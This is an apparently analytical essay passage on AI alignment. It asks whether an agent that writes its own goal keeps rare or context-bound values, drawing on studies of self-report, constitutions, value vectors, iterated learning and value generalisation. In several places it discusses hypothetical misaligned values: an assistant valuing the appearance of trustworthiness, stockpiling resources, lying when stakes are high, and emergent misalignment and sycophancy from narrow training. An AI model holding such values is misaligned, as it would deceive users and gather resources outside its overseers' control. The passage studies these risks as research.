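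An agent that infers its values from its past behavior can state the wrong one. If an assistant has always told the truth because it values honesty for its own sake, and its honesty has also kept users' trust, its record fits either value. It might write "keep users' trust" as its goal because this sounds like a good reason for telling the truth, and honesty would be left out even though it is just as easy to state.

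Agents may also give too much credit to whatever comes with an argument. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that both people and language models think better of a person who reasons carefully than of one who answers by intuition. In one control study, people still preferred the deliberate reasoner when both had the same score on a reasoning test, such as 95%. The study concerns reasoning problems, and nobody has shown that the preference carries over to values. If it does, a model might discount its tact because it has no argument for it.

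### How well models report their own preferences

Language models can report some of their own dispositions. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse decisions, and the models could then report which tendency they had acquired, although no text had stated it.

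Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested finer detail in *Self-Interpretability* by giving two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that no one could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. A random number between −100 and 100 determined how much each attribute counted, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each character but never the numbers. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for a character.

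The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their new choices had a correlation of about 0.85 with the intended ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The weights they reported had a correlation of 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights that explained their choices. Without this training, the same models gave reports almost unrelated to those weights, so common sense can't explain the correlations in the trained models.

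A correlation of 0.54 is low enough to allow serious errors. If the true and reported weights followed a joint bell curve, which is only roughly right here, about 32% of the reports would have the wrong sign, as when a model reports a preference for high ceilings but chooses low ones. In an explicit goal, such an error is worse than an omission, because the agent would work against something it had valued.

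Training can make these reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained the two models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to about 0.75. By the same rough calculation, 23% of the signs would still be wrong. The training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. When the models chose for new characters, using their own ideas of what each would like, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. They don't claim that the models introspect, since learning a preference might also teach a model to describe it.

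This is encouraging for values that have names. But the researchers listed the five attributes in the question, so the models only had to supply numbers, and they discarded answers that left out an attribute or invented one. An agent that writes its own goal has no such list. A closer test would train a model on a preference that has no common name, such as for answers that put bad news late but not last, and then ask it an open question about what it prefers.

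Open-ended answers do seem less reliable. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred small models' values both from the actions the models chose in 1,360 everyday dilemmas and from the values that came up first when the models were asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance. The two rankings of values correlated only weakly. Rankings from lists of different lengths also differed, with the five-argument lists agreeing least with the longer ones.

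The comparison somewhat exaggerates the inconsistency, because choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and a model's rankings varied even when it repeated the same task. Still, if a model's leading values change when it has room for ten arguments instead of five, the length of a self-written goal could affect which values come first as well as how many it includes. Nair and Wang also found that models' arguments for their preferred values were more varied but less specific. An agent that built its goal from such arguments might describe its strongest values in the vaguest terms.

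### How much a written list recovers

The closest thing to a direct measure of what a summary loses comes from research on people's preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of texts in which a person has marked the better one. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and counts how often applying each principle gives the person's choice. The few that match most often become a constitution, which a model then uses to try to reproduce the original choices. Guessing would get half of them right.

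The main test used choices from AlpacaEval, a collection of human judgments about chatbot answers. The researchers extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. They also reversed every choice and repeated the procedure, so that the principles had to describe preferences opposed to the model's own. GPT-4o wrote all the constitutions. The table gives the average agreement with the choices over six runs.

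| Choices | Model that judges the pairs | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

GPT-4o matched people's original choices less often when it was given the written principles than when it just picked the better answer. Findeis and colleagues think it probably focused on the short constitution where it would otherwise have used a more nuanced understanding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, improved slightly with the principles. Whether written principles help therefore seems to depend on whether they describe a preference better than the model already understands it. If this holds for an agent's own values, the most capable agents would lose the most by acting on a short written goal.

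The loss in this test is only about four points, and single runs with the constitution varied between 63% and 72%. The remaining disagreement of about 30% doesn't measure how much is hard to put into words, because GPT-4o disagreed with over a quarter of the choices even without a constitution, and the "right" answer was a majority vote of four people with ties broken at random. On the reversed choices, a few sentences had a large effect, raising GPT-4o's agreement from 26.9% to 66.4%.

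A list's length matters less once it covers the main rules. In another test, the researchers created 30 choices from three rules, including a preference for cats over dogs. Constitutions of one, three, five and ten principles recovered 52%, 75%, 87% and 90% of the choices. One perfect rule, with guesses for the remaining choices, would have recovered 67%, and three perfect rules would have recovered all of them. Much of the loss in the short constitutions therefore came from failing to find the right rules, and extra principles made up for it.

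The principles the method finds are often about style. In half of the runs on the original AlpacaEval choices, the constitution included a preference for wordy or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that people were consciously following such a rule. A longer answer is often more thorough, and thoroughness is harder to check than length. The researchers also expect the method to have more trouble with social and cultural biases, which people express in subtler ways. Its default settings discard any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs, so rarely used values would also be lost.

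The wordy constitutions resemble the student's complaint about the haystack, because in both cases something easy to say replaces whatever was guiding the choice. For tact, this is worse than omission, because an assistant that left tact out of its explicit goal might still be tactful out of habit. If it instead wrote "apologise before giving bad news", because many of its tactful answers included apologies, it would apologise to people who found that irritating and count this as success.

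Findeis and colleagues point out that different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that a principle was the real reason for a choice. An agent could write down a goal that reproduces nearly all of its past decisions and still misidentify the values behind them. The mistake would show only when the stated principle and the real value led to different actions.

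### Whether ethics can be codified

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that ethics can't be codified. However carefully someone writes down what a good person knows, he thought, applying the rules mechanically will be plainly wrong in some cases. A good person sees what a situation calls for without consulting rules, even unconsciously. If McDowell is right, an agent that replaced its values with a written goal would always lose something, and a longer text would delay the errors but not prevent them.

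Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to this kind of view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then mostly agree on how to apply them to new cases. If the examples of a word had nothing in common except the word itself, nobody could learn to apply it to new cases. A concept that people can learn must therefore follow some pattern, and a pattern can in principle be described. Their opponents can answer that the pattern may be visible only to people who share certain human interests and feelings, so a description in neutral terms would look like an arbitrary list.

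The reply is hard to reject for an AI in one sense. A network that behaves tactfully in new conversations computes its answers from a finite set of weights, so those weights already contain a description of its tact. But no one can read that description or put it into a goal of a few lines.

A pattern that can be learned may also take a long description. Imagine a child who learns tact from 20,000 occasions on which somebody approves or disapproves of what she said. Each reaction gives her at most one bit of information, so she can't have learned more than 20,000 bits from them. That limit is far above the 3,000 bits allowed for tact in the worked example. It also leaves out what she brought with her, such as an ability to read faces and a dislike of being embarrassed, which a description for a very different mind would have to spell out.

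The two sides disagree about whether a complete statement of a value exists, but an agent with a short goal needs a statement that is also brief. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that a complete statement exists, the one for tact might be too long to fit. Their argument matters more for an agent whose goal can be long, because it implies that each addition can bring the text closer to the value instead of leaving endless exceptions.

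Some values have short names but take much longer to state in full. The talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes three people who value honesty. One pays attention to whether she can fully endorse what she is saying, another to whether listeners might take his words to mean something stronger than he intends, and a third to whether rigorous methods support the claim. The speaker writes each on a separate "values card", which states what a person pays attention to when acting on the value. A goal of just "be honest" would leave out these differences.

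A card for tact could direct the assistant to notice whether the user is tired, how much he already suspects, and whether anyone else is listening. The card leaves the assistant to judge what to say, so McDowell could accept it. But it conveys more than "be tactful" does, because it identifies which features of the situation matter.

### Pointing at a concept

An agent may not need to describe a value if it can refer to it. People ask for "a Monet" without being able to define the style. If an AI already has a concept of tact, its goal can refer to that concept. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million), far fewer than the 1,500 bits that tact saves in the worked example.

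Researchers can already locate some values inside a model without defining them. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected answers from several small language models and sorted them by whether they expressed a given value, such as benevolence or tradition. They averaged each model's internal activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other. They call the difference, a list of numbers, a *value vector*. Adding it to the model's activity makes the model express the value more strongly. Vectors taken from English conversations also worked in other languages, which suggests they represent something more general than a set of English words.

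This works only if a value is a single thing one can point at. *Ah Motiva 2* argues that human values currently aren't, and gives the example of meeting an old friend after the friendship has lapsed. Warmth may return at once and then fade without restoring the habits that made up the friendship. One can imagine a mind regrowing the whole friendship from that feeling, but people usually don't. The essay leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind would have more separable values.

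If the assistant's tact is similarly spread across many concepts, the number of bits needed to specify it rises quickly. Pointing to 100 concepts at 20 bits each takes 2,000 bits, which is more than tact saves over 10,000 decisions, and the goal would need further bits to specify how the concepts fit together.

A goal that names a value may also pick out the wrong thing. A model trained on millions of conversations has a concept of what people consider tactful, which it uses to predict what they will say. Its own tact is a disposition it acquired in training, which may differ from that concept. Han and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind. They extracted a vector for each value twice, once from answers the models gave without any instruction about values and once from answers given after an instruction to prioritise the value. The two vectors overlapped, but each also had a distinct part.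 The part specific to uninstructed answers was active in a wider range of situations and made the models' responses more varied. Naming a value in a goal may therefore activate something narrower than the disposition the goal was meant to preserve.

Pointing is riskier still when an agent hands its goal to a successor, because the successor may have different concepts. Findeis and colleagues tested something similar by giving models from another developer a constitution that GPT-4o had written for the reversed choices. With it, GPT-4o reproduced 70% of the choices, Claude 3 Opus 59% and Claude 3 Haiku 60%. GPT-4o was therefore 20 points above the 50% expected from guessing, while the Claude models were 9 and 10 points above. The Claude models still largely followed the constitution, since Claude 3 Opus had agreed with only 24% of these choices without it.

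An agent could reduce this loss by adding examples to its description of the value, or by giving the successor a copy of its own weights and pointing to the concept in the copy. The second method preserves the concept exactly, but the successor must be able to interpret the old network and keep consulting it. If consulting it is slow, the successor may write its own summary of what it finds there, and would then face the same problem of putting the value into words.

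### Values that developers have already put into words

Developers can make a value easy to state before the AI reflects on it by training the model on written principles that describe the value. Anthropic, which introduced Constitutional AI, published a new, much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It contains few fixed rules and mostly explains the intended values and the reasons for them. A model trained on such a text can reuse the text's description of a value such as tact instead of having to find its own.

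There is evidence that models can apply written principles to cases the text never mentions. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 100 human choices that favoured the more helpful answer and 100 that favoured the more harmless one. A model was better at judging 1,000 new pairs of each kind with these constitutions than without them. They also cite work from 2023 in which models generalised from a principle as broad as "do what's best for humanity". But in both cases much of the content comes from the model reading the principles, since such a phrase is useful only to a model that already has a good idea of what is best for people.

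Han and colleagues found that the part of a value vector that appeared only when models were given an instruction made them more compliant with instructions in general, even in tasks unrelated to values, such as translation. Telling a model to be benevolent therefore seems to make it somewhat more benevolent and somewhat more obedient. This fits the claim in *The Specification Trap* that a model learns from a written text which answers count as compliant. If the assistant described itself based on such behaviour, it could reasonably conclude that it values following its constitution, and treat tact and honesty as part of that value.

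But Han and colleagues put the values into prompts, and training on a constitution may work differently because it changes the weights. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tactful conversations, and train only one of them on a text that explains tact. They would then ask each copy to write its own goals, train it further on those goals, and compare how the two copies behave in new situations. If the explanation helps, the copy trained on it should include tact in its goals more often and remain more tactful after the further training.

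A constitution could in principle put the values it omits at a disadvantage, because the things referred to most often get the shortest codes. This direct effect is small. If the constitution cuts the omitted values' share of all references to values from 50% to 10%, referring to one of them takes about 2.3 more bits, whereas even the assistant's easily stated values need 50 or 60. The omitted values are at a greater disadvantage when the agent reasons. It has ready-made sentences for the values in the text, but for the others it has to notice something in its own behaviour that nobody has described to it.

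## Whether rare and context-bound values are lost

The assistant may lose even values that are easy to put into words, such as refusing to help kill someone, because they rarely affect what it does. It may stop avoiding the exploitation of people in distress for the same reason.

No study has observed an agent writing its own final goal, so nobody knows how often an agent would leave out rare or context-bound values. Linguists have measured a similar loss in languages, where rare exceptions have been giving way to general rules for centuries. AI researchers have measured which values language models express, which values the models infer from examples, and how training on one value changes others.

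### Irregular verbs

The general rule for the English past tense is to add "-ed", but speakers have to remember a set of exceptions. Lieberman, Michel and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language*, listed 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English and are still in use. Of these, 145 were still irregular in Middle English and 98 are irregular today. "Help", "laugh" and "walk" are among the verbs that became regular.

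The researchers then grouped the verbs by how often each appears in a modern collection of 17.9 million words. A group's half-life is the time it takes for half of its irregular verbs to become regular.

| Share of all verb uses | Verbs in group | Examples | Now regular | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 2 | be, have | 0% | 38,800 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 11 | come, say | 0% | 14,400 |
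| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 37 | help, speak | 10% | 5,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 65 | climb, sing | 43% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 50 | grip, sting | 72% | 700 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 12 | delve, slink | 91% | 300 |

The two longest half-lives are extrapolations, since no verb in those groups has become regular. In the other groups, the half-life is roughly proportional to the square root of frequency, so a verb used 100 times less often becomes regular about 10 times as fast.

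Rarity counts against a verb less than it counts against a value under the survival condition. In the worked example, obedience affects 3,000 times as many decisions as the refusal to help kill, and a value saves bits in proportion to the number of decisions it affects. If values lasted as irregular verbs do, obedience would last only about 55 times as long as the refusal. There is also no frequency below which every irregular verb becomes regular. "Slink" is still irregular, while "help", which people use at least 100 times as often, has become regular.

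These figures depend on modern word frequencies, because too few Old English texts survive to count from. Lieberman and colleagues compared the modern frequencies of 50 verbs with their frequencies in a collection of Middle English texts and found that only five had changed by more than a factor of ten. *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of German verbs* confirms that frequency matters in German but finds that a verb's class matters too. A rare value's chances of surviving might likewise depend on how many similar values the agent has.

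A rule can also spread without displacing its exceptions. *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, which covers 160 years of American English, finds that the number of irregular verbs stayed largely constant. The share of regular verbs grew mainly because most new verbs are regular. This fits the long half-lives above, since a group with a half-life of 2,000 years would lose only about 5% of its members in 160 years. An agent could similarly apply a simple goal to new kinds of situations and keep its older values where they already guide its behavior.

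The comparison with values is weakest on the most important point, the effect of losing an exception. Speakers lost nothing when "helped" replaced the older form, because the two mean the same thing, but an assistant that loses its refusal to help kill will act differently when somebody asks. Linguists also think that rare irregular forms disappear because people learn them less easily and forget them sooner, which resembles further training more than an AI reflecting on its values.

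### Learning from the previous learner

Verb forms reach us through a long chain of speakers, each of whom learned from earlier ones. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyzed how such a chain affects what it passes on. In *iterated learning*, each learner observes what the previous one produced, forms a hypothesis about the rule behind it, and produces examples for the next learner. An AI's values would go through a similar chain if each new model learned them from records of its predecessor's decisions.

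The learners in this analysis use Bayes' rule. Each starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to every hypothesis before seeing any examples, and then adjusts those probabilities according to how well each hypothesis fits the examples. Some learners then *sample*, picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its adjusted probability. Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a chain of learners that sample, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability. The first learner's belief stops mattering because it influenced the examples only once, while the prior influences every step.

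Sampling learners end up at the prior however many examples they see, though more examples slow them down. Such changes can therefore happen without a bottleneck, in which each learner sees too few examples to pick up every exception, although researchers had often explained them that way.

For example, suppose each new model considers two possible goals that are identical except that one includes a refusal to help kill. The model gives that goal a prior probability of 20%. If its predecessor's record contains a request for help with killing, the model can tell from the response which goal the predecessor had. If the record contains no such request, it fits both goals equally well, and the model adopts the goal with the refusal 20% of the time.

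If each record contains 10,000 decisions, as in the earlier example, about 14% of records contain no such request. A model therefore has about an 11% chance of losing the refusal if its predecessor had it, and a 3% chance of gaining it if its predecessor didn't. If the first model has the refusal, its fifth successor has it with a probability of 59% and its tenth with 39%, and the probability eventually settles at 20%. If each record contains 50,000 decisions, only about one record in 22,000 lacks such a request. The decline would then take tens of thousands of generations, but the probability would still settle at 20%.

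The prior can also bring a value back. If new models gave the refusal a prior probability of 80%, it would end up in 80% of models even if the first one had lacked it. In Griffiths and Kalish's account, a prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, such as data from other areas, and need not be an innate belief. A language model learns from much human writing that condemns killing, so its prior may well favour the refusal. A rare value that people often write about could be more likely to survive in such a chain than a more common one that is specific to a single developer.

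If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, however, where their chain ends depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior. An agent that looks for the shortest description of its record is a learner of this kind, because looking for short descriptions amounts to giving shorter hypotheses a higher prior probability.

For such an agent, a value can pass the survival condition comfortably and still disappear after many rounds. The refusal takes 50 bits to state and saves 5 bits each time it occurs, so the agent includes it only if the record contains more than 10 refusals. A record of 100,000 decisions contains 20 on average, but about 1% of such records contain 10 or fewer by chance. An agent that learns from one of those leaves the refusal out. Its own record then contains no refusals, so its successors cannot recover the value. The chance of this happening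 within 50 rounds is about 42%. With a million decisions in each record, the risk is negligible.

Both results assume that models learn only from their predecessor's behaviour and all have the same prior. Developers could break the chain by adding the original training data to every round, or by testing each new model for the refusal and retraining it if it fails. A written goal can be copied without any inference. The words "refuse to help kill" are the same after 50 copies as after one, so copying preserves rare values as well as common ones. Rare values are at risk when an agent rewrites the text or infers a goal from behaviour.

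### Instructions that drop out of summaries

Repeated rewriting can happen within a single task. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for a long time may have to replace its earlier notes with a summary and continue from there. If the summary omits an instruction, later summaries can't restore it, because they build on that one.

Small risks add up here as they do in a chain of learners. If every summary had a 98% chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction would have about a 55% chance of surviving 30 summaries. An instruction such as "ask before deleting a client's files" might be less likely to survive, since it is irrelevant to most of the work the agent is summarising. An instruction the agent uses constantly is harder to overlook. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping standing instructions outside the summary and showing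 them to the model again each time.

An agent that has lost the instruction about files may still ask first, if it learned in training to be careful with other people's property. But if it later uses its notes to write a goal for its successor, it could leave out a restriction it had followed throughout the task.

### How many of a model's values are rare

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count so far of the values an assistant expresses. They started with 700,000 conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then listed the values each answer seemed to show, and found 3,307 different values, with an average of four mentions per conversation.

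A few of the values are very common. Helpfulness appears in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. These five make up nearly 24% of all mentions. But three quarters of the values each occur fewer than 4 times in 10,000 (0.04%). The assistant's refusal to help kill, assumed to occur 2 times in 10,000, would not be unusual among these.

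The common values are also the least tied to context. Huang and colleagues measured how much each value's frequency varies across tasks using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Transparency has the lowest figure at 1.23, followed by helpfulness at 1.30, so even for these values the standard deviation exceeds the average. Many other values are specialised. "Healthy boundaries" appears disproportionately in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology.

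An agent that listed only its most frequent values would therefore describe a competent professional and mention few of the values that restrain it. Claude strongly resisted the user in only 3.0% of the conversations, and values such as harm prevention typically appear in those. However, Claude tends to state its ethical values outright when it resists, whereas it often only implies its values in ordinary conversations. Some of its rarest values may thus be the ones it most often puts into words when they come up, which would make them more likely to be included in a written goal.

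The number of labels exaggerates how many separate values could be lost. "Patient autonomy", "learner autonomy", "team autonomy" and "personal autonomy" count as four values, but an agent that cared about people's autonomy in general could cover all of them with one clause. The researchers grouped the 3,307 labels into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5. A broad clause may still fail to preserve the rare values under it if the agent doesn't recognise the special cases. For example, an agent whose goal mentions autonomy may not notice when a patient is agreeing to a treatment out of fear.

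The count also leaves out the rarest values, because Huang and colleagues protected users' privacy by removing anything that came from only one or a few conversations. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but their judgments can't show whether Claude holds a value for its own sake, expresses it as a means to something else, or is adapting to the user.

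Some of the rare labels describe undesirable values. "Dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" each appear in under 0.16% of cases, and most such values appear in about 0.01%. The researchers suspected that some came from jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safety training. An agent that dropped every rare value would lose these, but it would also lose its moral scruples.

### Mistaking a surface feature for the value

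An agent's past behavior can also be consistent with both a value and a surface feature that accompanied it. If the assistant has always used formal language when it protected people in distress, it might write down only a preference for formality. It could then exploit a frightened user as long as it used formal language.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models attribute a user's choices to a value or to a surface feature. In a typical case, a model is shown a user who repeatedly chooses an AI that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally. The model must then predict whether the same user would choose an informal AI that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The first prediction follows the value and the second follows the style. The benchmark covers 11 values, 20 pairs of surface features that people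 had judged to be shallow, and settings such as healthcare and finance.

Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, predictions followed the deeper value in only 30% of 104,725 trials, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Showing the models 40 examples instead of a handful made almost no difference, as expected, since every example fitted both readings. In follow-up tests, models that reasoned step by step did worse, at 25%, and their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the figure only to 33%.

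Popular values had no advantage. The models followed tradition in 51% of trials and universalism in 42%, but fidelity and self-improvement much less often. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each value from 1 to 10 for popularity and distinctiveness. Each extra point of distinctiveness raised the odds of following the value by about 25%, while each extra point of popularity lowered them by about 14%. If a model had a 30% chance of following a value, one more point of distinctiveness would raise that to about 35%, and one more point of popularity would lower it to about 27%.

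If this pattern carried over to an agent describing itself, the refusal to help kill could be more likely to survive than its frequency suggests, because it stands out. But the pattern comes from an exploratory analysis of 11 values. Popularity is also different from how often a value influences behavior. Every value tested influenced all the examples in its trial, so the experiment doesn't compare a value that appears in 1 of 40 examples with one that appears in all 40. That comparison would be more useful for rare values.

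The models were also predicting a stranger's choices from examples in a prompt, not describing their own values, and they hadn't been trained on those examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the perfect overlap between value and style a worst case. In an agent's real record, some conversations with people in distress would be informal, which would help it tell value from style. The fewer conversations with people in distress it has, the less likely it is that any are informal, so this mistake is a greater danger for rare values.

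### From a narrow pattern to a broad disposition

A narrow pattern in training can also produce a disposition that affects behavior in almost every context. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding, known as emergent misalignment, that training models to write insecure code made them badly misaligned in general. The training examples fitted both a tendency to write unsafe code and a tendency to behave badly in general, and the models learned something closer to the general tendency.

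One would expect this finding if the general tendency were simpler for a network to represent than the same tendency with a condition attached, but the finding doesn't establish that by itself. One would also have to train models on the narrow tendency alone, perhaps by adding examples of good behaviour outside programming, and compare how much training each version took and how stable it was afterwards.

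Such generalisation could be good or bad for context-bound values. An assistant trained not to exploit people in distress might learn not to exploit anybody, which would replace a rare value with a common one. But an assistant trained to be less scrupulous in one setting, such as selling loans, might become less scrupulous in others. In both cases the context-bound value may never have existed as the developers intended it, in which case the agent's later summary can't have removed it.

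Liu and colleagues studied this kind of spread using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained separate copies of four base models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They then tested each copy on the other values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They scored each effect as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. For example, if training a model on kindness raises the share of scenarios in which it acts on honesty from 60% to 80%, the effect on honesty is 0.5, because half of the gap to 100% has closed. If the share instead falls to 30%, the effect is −0.5, because it has fallen halfway to zero.

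They wanted to predict these effects before any training. One method compared written descriptions of the values, assuming that training on one value would strengthen others with similar descriptions. Its predictions barely correlated with the measured effects, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activity when it acted for or against each value, much as Han and colleagues did to find their value vectors, and reached 0.45. No method of this kind could have exceeded about 0.89, because the effect of kindness on honesty can differ from the effect of honesty on kindness.

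Developers who train a model on a short written goal therefore can't tell from the goal's wording how training will affect the values it leaves out. Training on obedience and trust might strengthen or weaken the refusal to help kill, depending on how the model represents all three. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and less accurate, although nobody had trained them to value accuracy less. But a correlation of 0.45 is modest, so predictions based on it would often be wrong for a particular pair of values.

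The study didn't vary how often a value appeared in training, so it can't show whether rare values are more likely to weaken. But it did find that some values are rare in public preference data. One of its two training methods teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, and the researchers needed 4,000 pairs per value. They searched six public collections of human and AI preferences and found enough pairs for only 49 of the 66 values. Developers who relied on those collections would give the other 17 values little reinforcement, even if their constitution emphasized them.

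Liu and colleagues tested whether a model holds on to its values better when they fit together. They trained one model on 64 different sets of six values and called a set coherent if the model represented its values similarly. They then inserted text that went against the target values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models with more coherent sets were more likely to do so, with a correlation of 0.43, but there was no significant relation when coherence was measured from written descriptions instead. The correlation might mean that a value unlike the others in its set gives way more easily. However, the experiment measured how robust whole sets were, so testing this would require checking whether the odd value in each set was the one that failed.

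### Whether larger models simplify more

How much an agent loses may also depend on its size. Ngo expects larger networks to have less need for simple values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appears to find the opposite, and reports a consistent pattern: "The larger a model's parameter scale, the denser the value crystallization." Crystallisation here means that a model's answers gather tightly around one set of values.

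The researchers gave 106 language models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and priorities. They asked each question in 625 contexts, which varied conditions such as economic hardship and social pressure. They converted the answers into scores on ten broad values, including power, tradition and benevolence, which gave each model a cloud of points. They then reduced the ten dimensions to two and fitted an ellipse to each cloud, taking a smaller ellipse to mean denser values.

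Zhang and colleagues' own figures don't support the claim about size. The average spread is 0.159 for the closed commercial models, which they treat as larger and more capable, and 0.110 for the smaller open models. Averaging all twelve closed models they list widens the gap, giving 0.186. Two Claude models have by far the largest spreads, but without them the average is 0.129, still above the open models' average.

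Comparisons within families of models point in both directions:

| Smaller model | Spread | Larger model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.210 | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.169 | Qwen3-8B | 0.079 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 0.106 | Hunyuan-7B | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.065 | GPT-4.1 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.095 | GPT-4o | 0.116 |

Only two of the five families, both Qwen, fit the claim. Zhang and colleagues also show that clouds became denser from one generation of models to the next. But in two of the three families they follow, the successive models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size can't be the cause. Changes in training are a more likely cause, since they also found that training a model to follow instructions shrinks its cloud. Their regression includes the number of parameters, but it predicts how high a model scores on each value, not how widely its answers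 spread.

Even a reliable link between size and spread wouldn't settle the disagreement, because a small spread doesn't mean few or simple values. An assistant with hundreds of narrow values might give steady answers to survey questions that trigger none of them, while one with a single simple goal, such as pleasing whoever is asking, might give very different answers as the context changes. Ngo's claim is about how much an agent simplifies its values, which one would have to measure by counting the values it keeps or estimating how long a description they need.

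Zhang and colleagues also base an argument on memory capacity, citing an estimate that a language model can store about 3.64 bits per parameter. Once the training data far exceed that capacity, they argue, the model has to discard particulars and keep general regularities, including consistent ways of judging. But a larger model has more capacity, so it should have to discard less of the same data. The argument supports their claim only if developers increase the data faster than the size of the model.

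Values are also unlikely to be lost for lack of storage. At 3.64 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If each of the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues found took 3,000 bits, as tact does in the worked example, together they would take about 10 million bits, or 0.03% of the total. Values share that space with everything else the model learns, but a network of this size could still hold a very long list of them. This favours Ngo's view as far as the network is concerned, but the network's capacity doesn't help if developers, or the agent itself, limit the length of the written goal.

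In the survey, context influenced models' answers about 12% less overall when they reasoned step by step before answering. Their sensitivity to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, but their sensitivity to risk rose by 13%. If reflection had a similar effect, an agent might vary less between contexts but pay more attention to dangerous ones, which would help preserve a value such as the refusal to help kill. However, these are survey answers, and a model that mentions danger more readily won't necessarily act on it.

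Researchers could test the disagreement about capacity directly by training models of several sizes on the same decisions, a few of which depend on a rare value that no other value predicts. They would then train each model further without any such decisions, ask it to write down its goals, and give it new cases in which the rare value matters. If Ngo is right, the larger models should keep the value more often, in both their written goals and their decisions. The larger models should lose it more often if Zhang and colleagues are right about size and denser values are simpler.

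## What remains of a partly aligned system's good values

All six of the assistant's values were good or at least harmless, which is unlikely in a real system. Partly successful training would leave an AI with some good values, some bad ones, and some imitations, which lead to the same behaviour as a good value in nearly every situation that training covers. The *residue* is what remains of the good values after distillation. Even a large residue may do people little good if the goal gives it no influence over the most important decisions.

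### Good and bad values under each account

Suppose training also gave the assistant two values that Ngo expects users to reject: appearing trustworthy when it isn't, and stockpiling resources. The survival condition applies equally to good and bad values, so a bad value that rarely affects decisions can disappear too. Stockpiling may be harder to lose because spare money and computing time help with almost any task, so the value could affect many decisions.

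According to Ruthenis, the assistant keeps nearly all of its values, including the bad ones. Its behaviour can still get worse, because the same values lead to different choices when the stakes change. Suppose the assistant values telling the truth at 10 and every $1,000 at 1. It will then lie for $50,000 but not for $5,000. If it has only ever had the chance to gain small sums, it will look thoroughly honest.

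In shard theory, an agent plans with its most widely active values and can work around the rest, so a system with both good and bad values might end up with mostly good or mostly bad ones over time. Soares's argument about reflection implies that nobody can predict which without knowing how the agent settles conflicts between its values. If an agent can keep only what it can put into words, the good values that survive will be those that have names, perhaps in a narrower form than the dispositions they replace.

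### When a good value and its imitation agree

Being honest and appearing honest almost always lead to the same answer, so once one is in the goal, adding the other saves very little more. A short goal will probably include only one.

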